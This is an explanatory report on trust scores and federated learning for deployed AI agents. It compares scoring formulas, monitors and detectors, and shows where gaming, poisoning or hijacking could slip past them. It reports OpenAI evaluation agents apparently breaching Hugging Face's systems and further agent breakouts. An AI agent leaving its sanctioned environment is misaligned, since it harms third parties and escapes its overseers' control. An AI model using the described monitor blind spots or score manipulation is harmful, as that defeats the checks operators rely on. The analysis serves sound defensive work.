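# Trust scores and federated learning across deployed AI agents: what is shared, what stays local, and how privacy and poisoning attacks work

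## Agents, trust scores and federated learning: the background

An AI agent is software built on a language model that uses tools to act for a person or an organisation, for example by sending email, querying a database, issuing a refund or changing code. A trust score is a number that sums up the evidence on how far others can rely on an agent, and organisations use it to decide what the agent may do. Federated learning is a way for several organisations to train one shared model while each keeps its own data. Both address the problem that evidence of how agents behave, and of how attackers misuse them, is held in the private records of many separate organisations. Much of the work applying these ideas to agents dates from 2026 and consists largely of proposals and experiments on benchmark data.

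### Agents, operators and traces

An operator is the organisation that runs a set of agents and holds their records. Technical documents often call it a "tenant", meaning a customer with its own users, data and policies on a platform that many customers share. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Architecture for Multi-Tenant Agent Systems* (Kale, 2026) uses "tenant" this way and "operator" for the company behind the shared platform. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that individuals may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Kale works at Cisco Systems but wrote the draft as an individual, and it has no standing as a standard.

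A trace is the record of what an agent did in a task. *Federated Agent Optimization* (Yang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a sequence of steps, each containing the agent's context, the action it took (a message or a tool call), what it observed in return, and any feedback. Feedback often arrives only at the last step, when somebody learns whether the task succeeded. This makes the agent harder to judge, because a single verdict on a long trace gives little indication of which step went wrong.

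The trace of an agent that handles a shop's refunds would hold the customer's message and order history, the passage of refund policy that the agent retrieved, the call to the payment system (perhaps with the access token that authorised it), a manager's approval and the outcome. Kale's list of what agent systems record also includes plans and intermediate reasoning, reads and writes to the agent's memory, the decisions of safety policies, and routine measurements such as errors and delays. The measurements are mostly harmless. Other entries can contain credentials, regulated personal data, business records or third parties' material, and these are often the entries a reviewer most needs. For example, a reviewer cannot tell whether a refund was legitimate without seeing the message that prompted it and the order it concerned.

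### Identity, trust and permission

Verified identity ties an agent to an operator, usually through a cryptographic key, so that another party can check that a message came from the agent it names. It doesn't show whether the agent is any good, because a badly built agent, or one that an attacker has taken over, can still prove its identity. A trust score is a judgement of the agent's quality. The body that computes and signs the score, called the issuer, bases it on evidence such as tests or past behaviour. Permission is what a system lets the agent do, such as read certain rows of a table or spend up to a certain amount.

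People confuse identity, permission and trust because a valid login often settles all three at once in ordinary software. Assuming the same of agents is dangerous. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), which proposes a framework for how people and agents should hand tasks to one another, points to an old security problem called the confused deputy, in which an outsider tricks a program into misusing its valid credentials. The program still passes the identity and permission checks. A high trust score from last month does not help either, since the agent may have behaved well until it read the attacker's text.

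Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a design, which has not been deployed, that bases permissions on the stakes of the task as well as on the agent. For routine tasks with reversible effects, an agent could hold standing permissions based on verifiable attributes, such as membership of an organisation, a current safety certification or a reputation score above some threshold. In healthcare or critical infrastructure, it would get access only for the duration of the task, with a human approving the step where appropriate. An agent that delegates part of a job would pass on only the permissions that part requires. If an agent's reputation score fell suddenly, or an anomaly detector flagged its behaviour, the system would cancel its active credentials throughout the chain of delegation.

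Reputation is evidence about an agent that comes from others who have dealt with it. Tomašev and colleagues define it as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability. Trust, in contrast, is private and depends on context. It is the threshold that a delegator, the party handing over the task, sets for a particular task. An agent could have an excellent record over thousands of translations and still fall short of what a hospital requires before letting it handle patient files. The paper also defines trust as the delegator's degree of belief that the agent will carry out a task in line with its explicit constraints and implicit intent. The two definitions are compatible if the belief has to meet the threshold, but the paper uses "trust" for both.

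A trust score that an issuer signs and shows to everybody is closer to reputation in this sense than to trust. Each delegator still has to set its own threshold, and two delegators who see the same score may reasonably treat the agent differently.

Trust scores are based on data from monitoring agents. Some monitoring looks only at the result of a task, and some follows the intermediate steps, which takes more resources. Only the second kind can catch an agent that reached the right answer by a forbidden route. A score can therefore reflect only what was monitored, whatever formula the issuer uses.

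### Why the evidence is split between organisations

Attackers can try the same trick on many operators, but each operator's traces normally stay where they arose. Kale attributes this to contracts, data protection law, company security policy and isolation between tenants. Yang and colleagues add that an agent's experience is so entangled with user data, business rules and proprietary tools that an operator cannot easily extract and share the useful part. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* that each operator therefore sees only a fraction of all attacks, and that those that would gain most from other operators' unsafe examples cannot obtain them.

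On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face analysed a log of more than 17,000 events on its own systems but did not know which model was behind the attack. The evidence that could identify it was at OpenAI. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the first alert that led its staff to the activity came on 19 July, and they connected it to the breach on 20 July. That day, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left behind, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials in its own response. OpenAI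 concluded that its own agents, running in an internal cybersecurity evaluation, had likely carried out the breach, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

The case is good evidence that the records were split, but it is no evidence that federated learning would have prevented anything. The two companies connected their investigations by comparing specific credentials and account names, which are the kind of exact, private details that federated training is meant to keep local. Hugging Face also said that a benefit of using its own systems was that no attacker data, and none of the credentials in the log, left its environment. A victim with that concern will hesitate to share the log.

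Late disclosure and fear of legal consequences make the split worse. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, published on 12 November 2026, reports that OpenAI and other AI firms disclosed a series of further agent breakouts, often weeks or months after the event and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. The task force, a group of advisers to the US president, discussed how providers of critical infrastructure might report attacks without fear of legal consequences. US businesses that share information about digital threats rely on protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was due to expire in December 2026.

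### Federated averaging

Federated learning lets organisations train a shared model without sharing their records. In each round, a server sends every participant the current model. Each participant trains it on data it holds, which changes the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. The participant sends those changes back as its update. The server combines the updates into a new model, and the next round begins.

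The best-known rule for combining them is federated averaging, in which an update counts in proportion to the number of examples behind it. In the notation of Yang and colleagues:

θ⁺ = θ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) Δₖ

Here θ stands for the model's weights before the round and θ⁺ for the weights after it. Δₖ is the change that participant k proposes, nₖ is its number of examples, and n is the total across all participants.

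Suppose three operators train a shared model, and consider just one of its weights.

| Operator | Examples | Share of the total | Proposed change | Share × change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| C | 600 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.06 |
| Combined | 1,000 | 1.0 | | 0.08 |

If the weight was 1.00 before the round, it is 1.08 afterwards. The server does the same for every weight in the model, possibly millions of them, and repeats the process over many rounds.

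Operator C holds more than half of the data and proposed to lower the weight, but the weight went up because B proposed a much larger increase. If the server had counted each operator equally, the change would have been about 0.17. The arithmetic alone cannot show which figure is better. If B has met an attack that C has not yet seen, the increase may be what C needs. But if C's business is simply different from B's, the shared model may work less well for C than one that C trained alone.

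Yang and colleagues therefore add a condition for taking part, based on what they call the collaboration gain. This is the performance of an operator's agent on that operator's own tasks after federation, minus the performance it would have reached without federation. A rational operator joins only if it expects the gain to be zero or positive. Average performance across all operators can improve even when one operator's gain is negative.

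Kale names two risks that remain when records stay local. An update can leak data because the changes to the weights depend on the training examples, and an attacker can sometimes recover those examples from the changes. A participant can also send a malicious update designed to make the shared model fail, either generally or only in cases the attacker has picked.

### Where trust scores and shared training meet

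An issuer can compute a trust score from traces, and operators can also use traces to train a detector, a model that scores messages, actions or agents for signs of attack or unsafe behaviour. The detector's output can become evidence for the trust score. FGLGuard, a detector that Yu and colleagues built, gives every agent in a group a risk value between 0 and 1 before a tool call or a final answer. Yu and colleagues use this value immediately to decide whether to release an output, ask for one rewrite or refuse it. An issuer could also store these values and lower the trust score of an agent whose risk was repeatedly high.

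The server could in turn use trust scores to exclude operators whose agents score badly, or to give their updates less weight in the average. Kale would allow something similar, since a policy authority defines which tenants are eligible for training and a coordinator enforces the rule when it selects participants for a round. But the draft does not base eligibility on an agent's trust score, and using scores this way remains a possibility rather than a documented practice.

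Using agents' trust scores to decide how much their operator's updates count has risks. A trust score describes an agent, but an update comes from an operator, and an operator with well-behaved agents can still send a malicious update. Excluding operators with low scores would be worse for the detector, because an operator whose agents attackers heavily target may have low scores and also the most useful examples of attacks, which the federation exists to collect. Errors could also reinforce themselves. A detector that wrongly lowers the scores of one operator's agents would reduce that operator's influence on the next version of the detector, making the error less likely to be corrected.

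NVIDIA FLARE is a production system that runs federated training across sites, but its existence doesn't show whether anyone trains on the traces of deployed agents this way in production. *FedReady* (Xu, Roth and colleagues, 2026) builds on FLARE and uses language-model agents to help select suitable sites and prepare each site's data before training starts. The agents have no role in the training itself. Its imaging experiment used 39 public collections of retinal data, run as simulated private sites on one machine. The resulting models analyse images of the eye and are not trained on the traces of deployed agents.

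FGLGuard is closer in subject because it trains on records of agents at work. However, its "operators" are portions of benchmark datasets, and the tests that Yu and colleagues call live are runs on a benchmark. *Federated Agent Optimization* sets out the problem and classifies methods for it. These were the three closest papers in an arXiv search for work since October 2025, and none reports separate agent operators training a shared model in production. Such a system could still exist, since the search did not cover company announcements or press reports, and a firm could run one without publishing anything about it.

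## How a trust score is computed for one agent

An issuer starts with a list of outcomes from an agent's traces, such as whether the agent handled each refund correctly. To turn the list into a score, the issuer has to decide how much old outcomes count, how much worse a leaked password is than a late reply, and what to assume about an agent with no record. Two issuers that decide differently can compute quite different scores from the same list.

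### From outcomes to a number

The beta reputation system, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed in 2002, counts outcomes. For an agent with r good outcomes and s bad ones:

score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 have the same effect as starting every agent with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. An agent without a record therefore scores 0.5, and a single success doesn't produce a perfect score. The name comes from the beta distribution, a curve showing how likely each possible success rate is. The curve is flat before any evidence arrives, each outcome reshapes it, and the formula gives its mean. The score leaves out the curve's width, which shows how uncertain the estimate is. An agent with no record and an agent with 50 successes and 50 failures both score 0.5, even though the issuer has much more evidence about the second.

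An exponential moving average gives recent outcomes more influence. With a weight of 0.1 on the newest outcome, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the rule is:

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × newest outcome

Each outcome loses a tenth of its remaining influence whenever another arrives, so after seven more outcomes it counts for about half as much.

An agent with 18 successes and 2 failures has a beta score of 19/22, or 0.86, regardless of their order. Its moving average depends on the order. If the failures came first, the average drops from 0.5 to 0.405 and then climbs to 0.91. If they came last, it climbs from 0.5 to 0.925 and then drops to 0.75.

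| Rule | Failures first | Failures last |
|---|---|---|
| Beta | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Moving average, weight 0.1, starting at 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Beta with a forgetting factor of 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

Which rule is better depends on why the agent failed. If failures are random, their order carries no information, and the beta rule makes better use of the record. If someone took over the agent after its eighteenth task, most of the record describes its behavior before the takeover. The beta rule reacts slowly to such a change when the record is long. After 1,000 successes, ten failures in a row lower a beta score from 0.999 to 0.989, but would lower a moving average from 1 to 0.35.

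The last row of the table shows a compromise, in which the issuer multiplies both counts by a forgetting factor, a number below 1, before adding each new outcome. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) used a factor of 0.9 to track trust between negotiating agents. With that factor, if each round adds one unit of evidence, the total can never exceed 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10. The score therefore approaches 11/12 (about 0.92) for an agent that always succeeds and 1/12 (about 0.08) for one that always fails.

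Because of these bounds, an agent that fails once in 50 tasks and an agent that fails once in 1,000 would both score around 0.9 most of the time. Under the plain beta rule, an agent needs 998 successes in a row to reach 0.999. A forgetting factor close enough to 1 to allow 0.999 would also make the score fall slowly after an agent is hijacked. A single score of this kind therefore cannot both distinguish finely between reliable agents and respond quickly to change.

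### Idle agents, serious failures and new agents

Forgetting can also depend on elapsed time. If the two counts shrink over time, an idle agent's beta score drifts back to 0.5, the score of an unknown agent. Other designs subtract points for inactivity, which treats silence as bad behaviour. Microsoft's *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring*, a tutorial for the company's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, includes an example that deducts 2 points an hour on a scale of 0 to 1000 until the agent does something positive. An agent that scored 800 at 5 p.m. on Friday and did nothing all weekend would have 672 at 9 a.m. on Monday. An agent that runs once a month to close the accounts would lose 1,440 points in the 30 days between runs, more than the whole scale.

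Some decay in a trust score is reasonable because an agent's tools, data and attackers change even while it is idle. But the right rate depends on how often the agent normally works, and a single rate for all agents will unfairly lower the scores of those that work only occasionally.

Some failures matter far more than others, so an issuer using the beta rule can apply severity weights, which count a serious failure as several ordinary ones. If one of the two failures in the example leaked a customer's file and the issuer counts it as ten failures, the score falls from 0.86 to 19/31, or 0.61. The weighted score no longer estimates how often the agent succeeds, because it includes the issuer's view of how bad the leak was.

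In Microsoft's example, an agent loses 50 points for a policy violation with a severity of 0.5, halfway between minor and critical. Another agent that had interacted with it loses 7.5 points. The tutorial sets this spillover at 0.3 of the original loss, which would be 15 points, and does not explain why the second agent loses only half of that. The spillover makes some sense because a compromised agent may have passed on harmful instructions, but it also penalises an agent that received the instructions and refused them.

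The starting score has a lasting effect. In a moving average that gives each new outcome a weight of 0.1, the starting score still has 12% of the weight after 20 outcomes. A low starting score can keep a new agent from getting the work it needs to build a record, but a high one gives the operator of a low-scoring agent a reason to register it again under a new name.

### Composite scores and gates

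Most proposed scores combine several measurements, usually as a weighted mean. Each measurement gets a value between 0 and 1, and the issuer multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results. A high value can therefore make up for a low one. If security has a weight of 0.25, an agent with 0 for security and 1 for everything else scores 0.75. An agent with 0.75 for everything gets the same score, although few operators would want to treat the two agents alike.

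A gate is a condition that high scores on other parts cannot offset, such as a minimum security value before the agent may touch customer data. Using the lowest part as the score has a similar effect, and would give zero to the agent that failed on security. A weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the parts instead of adding them, is less severe. If the agent had 0.1 for security and full marks elsewhere, its score would be 0.78 with the ordinary weighted mean, 0.56 with the geometric mean and 0.1 with the minimum.

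Gates can also lock out a good agent when a faulty monitor wrongly reports one part as low, and this will happen more often as an issuer adds gates. Gates are best kept for parts where a failure would be unacceptable and the measurement is good.

### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft released the toolkit in April 2026 as software that checks agents' actions before they happen. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* argues that a fixed division into trusted and untrusted agents does not match reality, and that scores which change with behaviour suit agents better. The tutorial lists five inputs:

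| Input | Weight | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | 0.25 | Results of policy checks |
| Security posture | 0.25 | Whether the agent stays within its boundaries |
| Output quality | 0.20 | Whether recipients accept its output |
| Resource efficiency | 0.15 | Whether it keeps to its computing budget |
| Collaboration health | 0.15 | Successful handshakes with other agents |

Each input is a moving average with a weight of 0.1 on the newest signal. The total runs from 0 to 1000, and an agent starts at 500. The tutorial divides the scale into five bands, and *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a post on a Microsoft engineering blog, describes what an agent may do at each level.

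| Score | Band | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| 900 and above | Verified partner | Full system access, including changes to policies |
| 700–899 | Trusted | Coordination across agents and elevated tool access |
| 400–699 | Standard | Standard tools within the assigned scope |
| 200–399 | Probationary | Read-only access in a sandbox |
| 0–199 | Untrusted | Read-only access in a sandbox |

Operators can change the thresholds, and the two documents are not fully consistent. According to mosiddi, new agents start at the lowest permission level, which is for scores below 400, but a starting score of 500 would put them one level higher. By default, the toolkit also revokes an agent whose score falls below 300, so an agent would lose all access before reaching the untrusted band.

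The tutorial gives the weights but not the full formula for the total. If the total is a plain weighted sum, even an agent with zero for security would score 750 if it had full marks elsewhere, which would make it "trusted" and give it elevated tool access. An agent with a perfect record could cross its security boundary four times in a row and still be a verified partner. It would lose that status at the fifth violation, when its score would fall to 898.

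A new agent's score could also rise quickly. The toolkit's standard way to record a completed task sends one positive signal for output quality and another for policy compliance. A failed task lowers only output quality because, as Microsoft explains, an agent may fail at a task and still follow the rules. But an agent may also complete a task by breaking the rules, which raises its compliance score unless another component notices and records the violation. Assuming again a plain weighted sum, with every input starting at half its maximum, 21 completed tasks would take a new agent from 500 to 700 without any evidence about its security.

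The toolkit also has checks that apply whatever an agent's total score. With the tutorial's settings, a behaviour monitor suspends an agent for 15 minutes if it makes more than 100 tool calls in a minute, fails 20 times in a row or is refused forbidden capabilities 10 times. According to mosiddi, another component restricts an agent when more than 1% of its actions violate policy. However, the tutorial leaves developers to connect the behaviour monitor to the score, and its example policy has a rule that allows verified partners unconditionally, overriding the rules that deny access.

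Microsoft reports more than 9,500 tests of the software. Tests like these can show that the code computes the score as designed. Finding out whether agents with high scores go on to behave better would require a record of deployed agents.

### SwarmScore

Stone (2026), in *SwarmScore V1*, proposes a score for marketplaces where agents sell services. The document is an individual Internet-Draft, and this version was due to expire in September 2026. Stone works at SwarmSync.AI, the company behind the scheme. The score uses two records from the past 90 days, browser tasks and payment transactions:

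score = 400 × (share of browser tasks verified) × min(1, browser tasks / 100)
 + 600 × (share of transactions settled) × min(1, transactions / 50)

The "min" terms scale the score with volume, so that an agent cannot get a high score from one lucky success. But up to 100 browser tasks and 50 transactions, they also reduce the formula to 4 points for each verified task and 12 for each settled transaction, so failures don't lower the score. An agent that settled all of its 25 transactions gets 300 points for them, the same as an agent that settled 25 out of 50.

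SwarmScore adds a gate to the weighted sum. The Standard tier requires 700 points, at least 50 browser tasks and at least 25 transactions. The Elite tier requires 850 points, 100 tasks and 50 transactions. An agent with 50 settled transactions and only 25 browser tasks, all successful, has 700 points but can't enter the Standard tier because it has completed too few browser tasks.

But the gate applies to volume, not success rates. An agent with a perfect record on 100 browser tasks could have a quarter of its 100 transactions end in a dispute or refund and still reach Elite with exactly 850 points. If half ended that way, it would have 700 points and qualify for Standard. A minimum success rate for each record would prevent this.

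Marketplaces normally hold a buyer's payment in escrow until the agent delivers. Under Stone's proposal, a score of 700 reduces the amount held to 44%, so an agent with a $1,000 job gets $560 upfront. The agent that reached 700 despite failing in half its transactions would get the same advance as one that reached it honestly and reliably.

Stone acknowledges that the score does not measure honesty, safety or breadth of skill, and plans a second version with hidden safety tests. The score also uses a 90-day window instead of gradual decay, so a failure counts in full on day 90 and not at all on day 91.

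### Scores taken from messages

Counting outcomes works only when somebody finds out how a task ended, which may take weeks. Another approach is to score what an agent writes as it works. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) introduces A-Trust, a method for groups of agents that message one another. A-Trust checks each message for six faults: factual error, faulty logic, irrelevance, bias, lack of clarity and poor language.

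A-Trust uses attention weights, the numbers inside a language model that determine how much it uses each earlier piece of text. A separate model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, processes the message and its context. This model has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads. For each head, A-Trust averages the attention weights from the last piece of text to the message, then averages across the layers to get 32 numbers per message. Six simple statistical models, one for each fault, convert these numbers into probabilities.

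He and colleagues trained the six models on more than 20,000 messages. Each bad message had exactly one of the faults. Bad messages tended to draw more attention than good ones, and different faults activated different heads. Averaging across layers probably throws away useful information, because a head's number in one layer has no connection to the same number in another.

The evaluation compared A-Trust with two simpler methods, perplexity and a prompted judge. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the text. A prompted judge is a language model, here GPT-4o, that is asked to rate the message for each fault. The test used four kinds of attack on groups of agents that answered physics and general-knowledge questions, solved mathematics problems and wrote code.

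| Method | Malicious messages caught | Messages flagged in correctly solved tasks | Seconds per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Trust | 77–90% | 7–10% | 0.41 |
| Perplexity | 43–65% | 2–6% | 0.05 |
| Prompted judge | 50–68% | 4–10% | 11.71 |

Perplexity raised fewer false alarms than A-Trust, so a stricter threshold may explain part of its lower detection rate. The comparison with the judge is more convincing because the judge raised nearly as many false alarms as A-Trust and still missed far more attacks. But the judge was GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and a newer model might do better. A-Trust also caught 79–89% of malicious messages when the agents ran on GPT-4o, so an issuer can use the method without seeing inside the agents' own models.

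Filtering out suspicious messages prevented much of the damage. In one arrangement, an attacker who rewrote messages in transit made the group refuse 94.6% of the physics questions, and A-Trust reduced this to 23.5%. The filter also removed some useful messages. He et al. put the loss of accuracy without an attack at under 2%, but some of the losses in their results are larger. For example, the error rate on coding tasks rose from 28.7% to 32.8%.

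A-Trust performs worst at detecting factual violations. At the chosen threshold, it caught 91% of them but also flagged 33% of the messages without one. For this reason, He and colleagues send uncertain cases to another model that can search the web. The other five checks concern how a message reads and whether it fits its context, so an instruction to send a customer's file to the wrong address could pass them if it is relevant, clear and well written.

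The system removes an agent if A-Trust flags more than 80% of its messages over its last 20 queries. In the tests, this rule removed every malicious agent and no honest ones. But an agent that attacked in only half of its messages would stay well below 80%. He and colleagues also discuss attackers who behave well at first to build up trust. They argue that the message filter would still catch these attackers later, but they did not test this.

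### Scores that depend on the task

An agent can be excellent at arithmetic and poor at finding facts, and a single score hides the difference. Feng, Yang and Poria (2026), in *Σ-Mem*, keep a record for each agent that gives different scores for different tasks. A language model turns each task into a list of numbers called a direction, so that similar tasks point in similar directions. After the task, the system learns whether the agent's answer was right and updates the agent's record, a matrix M:

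M ← γM + ηcφφᵀ

Here φ is the direction of the task, and c is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The factor γ, which is below 1, reduces the weight of older evidence, and η sets how much one task counts. To score the agent for a new task, the system computes φᵀMφ using the new task's direction. The result is a running total of past successes minus past failures, each weighted by its age and by the square of its similarity to the new task. A success on an identical kind of task counts in full, a success on a task with a similarity of 0.5 counts for a quarter, and a success on an unrelated task counts for nothing.

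Feng and colleagues tested the method with three small models, one strong in mathematics, one in answering questions from documents and one in coding. On six benchmarks that the system had not trained on, always using the model with the best overall record gave 57.5% correct answers, majority voting gave 59.1%, and choosing a model for each task by its Σ-Mem score gave 60.7%. The gain over a single overall score is modest but clear. Picking the best model for each part of the benchmarks with hindsight gave 60.8%, so a better way to choose could have added little.

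A second experiment changed which model was reliable. When the change was almost complete, 71.1% of the answers that a weak coordinating model selected with Σ-Mem were correct, up from 46.2% without it. When half of the history favoured the old model and half the new one, Σ-Mem lowered the accuracy of four of the five coordinating models by 2 to 4 percentage points. Feng and colleagues describe this as a faithful reflection of ambiguous evidence, which may be true, but an operator would still have done better to ignore the scores in those cases.

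Σ-Mem also needs feedback on which answers were right. The benchmark supplied this feedback in the experiments, and accuracy rose as the share of tasks with feedback grew from 5% to 100%. An operator whose agents write reports or negotiate contracts may never get clear feedback on most of their work.

### Whether better scores lead to better decisions

An accurate score is useful only if someone acts on it sensibly. Sarker and colleagues tested this with agents that negotiated over a series of simulated projects. Five parties negotiated five issues, and a deal needed four votes. One party secretly wanted every negotiation to fail, but there was always a deal that suited the other four, who could pass it without the saboteur's vote. After each negotiation, the agents scored one another and carried the scores into the next.

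The study compared three ways to produce the scores. In the beta version, the language model counted good and bad actions, and a formula turned the counts into a score. In the second version the model applied a fixed rubric, and in the third it chose its own criteria. Letting the model choose worked best for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in about 98% of assessments, but worst for Grok 4.1 Fast, at 75–89%. The rubric worked best for Grok and worst for Gemini. The beta version came second for both models, at 90–95%, which makes it a sensible choice when an issuer does not know which method suits its model.

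Knowing who the saboteur was did not lead to more deals by itself. With scores but no advice on how to use them, neither model reached agreement significantly more often than without scores. Instructions made a large difference to Grok in the games with one hard bargainer, an honest party that holds out for better terms:

| What the honest agents had | Games that ended in agreement |
|---|---|
| No scores | 45.5% |
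| Beta scores, no instructions | 35.5% |
| Instructions, with every score fixed at 0.5 | 49.0% |
| Instructions, with random scores | 55.5% |
| Instructions, with the scores from the version without instructions | 66.0% |
| Instructions and beta scores throughout | 68.5% |

The increase from 35.5% to 66.0% is the most informative result, because the scores were formed in the same way and only the instructions differed. In many of the failed games, the saboteur and one hard bargainer rejected a deal that was good enough for the hard bargainer, and those two votes were enough to block it. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur but rarely inferred that this made its own vote decisive.

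The benefit did not appear everywhere. In games with two hard bargainers, the same change of instructions raised Grok's agreement rate by only 3.5 points, which could be chance. Gemini identified the saboteur more accurately than Grok but gained less from the instructions, which had no clear effect on it. An issuer therefore needs to do more than publish a score, because the people or agents who receive it also need to know what to do with an agent at 0.4.

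### What a score can mean

A score is calibrated if it matches the success rate on later tasks. Among agents that score 0.86, about 86% of the next tasks should succeed. An issuer can check this by grouping agents with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with its later success rate.

The beta rule is calibrated only if each agent's success rate stays constant, its outcomes don't influence one another, and every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally common among agents. The last condition is unlikely to hold. If agents on a platform typically succeed 95% of the time, a new agent's score of 0.5 is far too low. The issuer could instead start with 19 imaginary successes and 1 imaginary failure, and the agent with 18 successes and 2 failures would then score 37/40, or 0.93, rather than 0.86.

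Scores can rank agents correctly and still be badly calibrated. In the negotiation study, the beta scores of honest agents rose to 0.75–0.80, while the saboteur's stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, near its starting score of 0.5. The language models reported plenty of good behaviour by honest agents but much less bad behaviour by the saboteur. An operator comparing the agents' scores would have found the saboteur, but a rule that blocked every agent below 0.4 would have let it through.

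A composite score of 750 that mixes security, output quality and computing costs does not estimate any particular event, so it can't be checked until the issuer names one. The obvious choice would be the rate of serious incidents in each score band, but estimating the rate of rare events takes a lot of evidence. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, an issuer needs about 3,000 tasks without a failure. The 100 browser tasks and 50 transactions behind a full SwarmScore are far too few.

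All of these methods also assume that the agent that earned the record is the one that will do the next task. But an operator can replace an agent's model, rewrite its instructions or add a tool without changing its name or cryptographic key. The example registry entry in Microsoft's tutorial lists an agent's name, sponsor, capabilities and key but not its model or instructions, and Stone's sample certificate omits them too. An agent would therefore keep its score after its model was replaced.

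An issuer could tie each score to a particular configuration and start over after every change. That would be accurate but wasteful, since most updates are small and operators would lose their record each time. It would be more practical to keep part of the old evidence after a small change and require new tests after a large one. Someone would have to decide which changes count as large, and a one-line change to an agent's instructions can matter more than a new model.

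Microsoft's toolkit can also look for changes in behaviour by comparing the mix of an agent's recent actions with its history, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the tutorial's example, it raises an alert when the divergence exceeds 0.5. This would catch an agent that suddenly starts doing something new most of the time. But it would miss an agent that went from equal numbers of file reads and database queries to four file reads for every query, because the divergence would be below 0.3. It would also miss an agent that kept reading files at the usual rate but started reading the wrong ones, because the mix of actions would not change.

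### Fixed permissions instead of scores

An operator could skip scores and give each agent only the access its task needs, however well it has behaved. The main argument for this is that the damage a hijacked agent can do depends on its access, not its record. An attacker who takes over an agent with a score of 950 in Microsoft's scheme gets full system access, including the power to change the policies meant to restrain it. Many months of good behaviour would have made the agent a better target. Fixed permissions are also easier to audit, because nobody has to reconstruct the score at the time of an incident.

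They do not respond to evidence. If an agent begins to fail or probe its boundaries, its access stays the same until somebody intervenes. They also do not help an operator choose between two agents that both have the necessary permissions, the kind of choice for which Σ-Mem's scores proved useful.

Fixed and score-based permissions can work together if scores only ever reduce access. The operator sets a fixed upper limit for the task, and a low or falling score reduces what the agent may do within it. Microsoft's toolkit already has some of the parts, such as rules that require two people to approve a deletion and a ban on agents passing on more access than they have, but its default bands give agents more access as their scores rise. Neither Microsoft's documents nor Stone's draft reports a test of score-based permissions against fixed ones, so the case for giving agents more access for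 a good record rests only on argument. A fixed limit is safer for an agent that can move money or delete data, because a wrong score may then inconvenience the operator but cannot give an attacker extra access.

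## How scores pass between organisations and how they are manipulated

An issuer can inspect an agent's traces before computing its trust score, but an organisation meeting the agent for the first time usually sees only the score. A signature and timestamp can show who issued the score and when, but not whether the agent's behaviour justifies it. In the public agent registries that researchers measured in 2026, most reviewers appear to be linked to one another, and a few cents or less was often enough to raise an agent's score above a high threshold.

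### What a stranger has to check

Hood (2026), in *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification*, proposes rules for passing scores between organisations that use the Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP), which Hood has also proposed. The specification is an individual Internet-Draft. Under its rules, an agent has an identity document signed by its issuer. If the document contains a trust score, the recipient must check four things before using the score to decide what the agent may do:

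- The issuer's signature is valid.
- The score lies between 0 and 1.
- The document gives the time at which the issuer computed the score, and the score is recent enough for the operation.
- The issuer is one whose scores the recipient accepts.

Anyone can create a key and sign a score of 0.99, so a list of accepted issuers is needed to stop an agent from vouching for itself. The signature covers both the score and the time, so an agent cannot put a new date on an old score. Under Hood's version of June 2026, recipients were to reject a score without a time. Under the version of 30 October, they are to treat the agent as having no score but accept the rest of the document, because a missing time is no reason to doubt the agent's identity.

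Hood suggests that the maximum age should depend on what the agent wants to do:

| Operation | Suggested maximum age of the score |
|---|---|
| Reading or searching | 24 hours |
| Running a task with no outside effects | 1 hour |
| Changing outside data or carrying out a transaction | 5 minutes |
| Delegating work with elevated authority | 1 minute |
| Making a purchase or payment | 30 seconds |

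The last two limits do not fit the rest of the draft, which calls for issuers to refresh the scores of such agents at least every 5 minutes. At 5-minute intervals, a score is less than 30 seconds old only a tenth of the time, so an agent would usually have to wait before it could pay. The limits also apply to when the score was calculated rather than to the age of the evidence, so a score computed ten seconds ago can still fail to reflect a theft that nobody has noticed yet.

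Hood keeps an agent's identity tier separate from its score. The tier describes how well the agent's identity is verified. A Tier 1 agent has passed a cryptographic check, such as proof that its operator controls an internet domain. In Tier 2, the operator only claims an affiliation, and Tier 3 is for experiments. The score describes behaviour, which can change while the identity stays the same. A Tier 1 agent that behaves badly might score 0.30, well below a Tier 2 agent with a score of 0.85. If one number covered both, a dishonest operator could offset an agent's bad behaviour by verifying its identity.

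However, the draft partly undoes this separation, because one of its five suggested inputs to the score is provenance, which includes how the issuer verified the agent's identity. A recipient that checks the tier and then the score may therefore count the same evidence twice.

### Credit bureaus and secret formulas

Hood lets each issuer choose its own scoring formula and compares issuers to credit bureaus such as Experian and Equifax. Bureaus collect evidence about a borrower from many lenders, turn it into a score with a private formula and sell the result. Two bureaus may score the same person differently, and lenders choose which score to trust. Hood proposes the same kind of market for agents and invites existing bureaus to join it.

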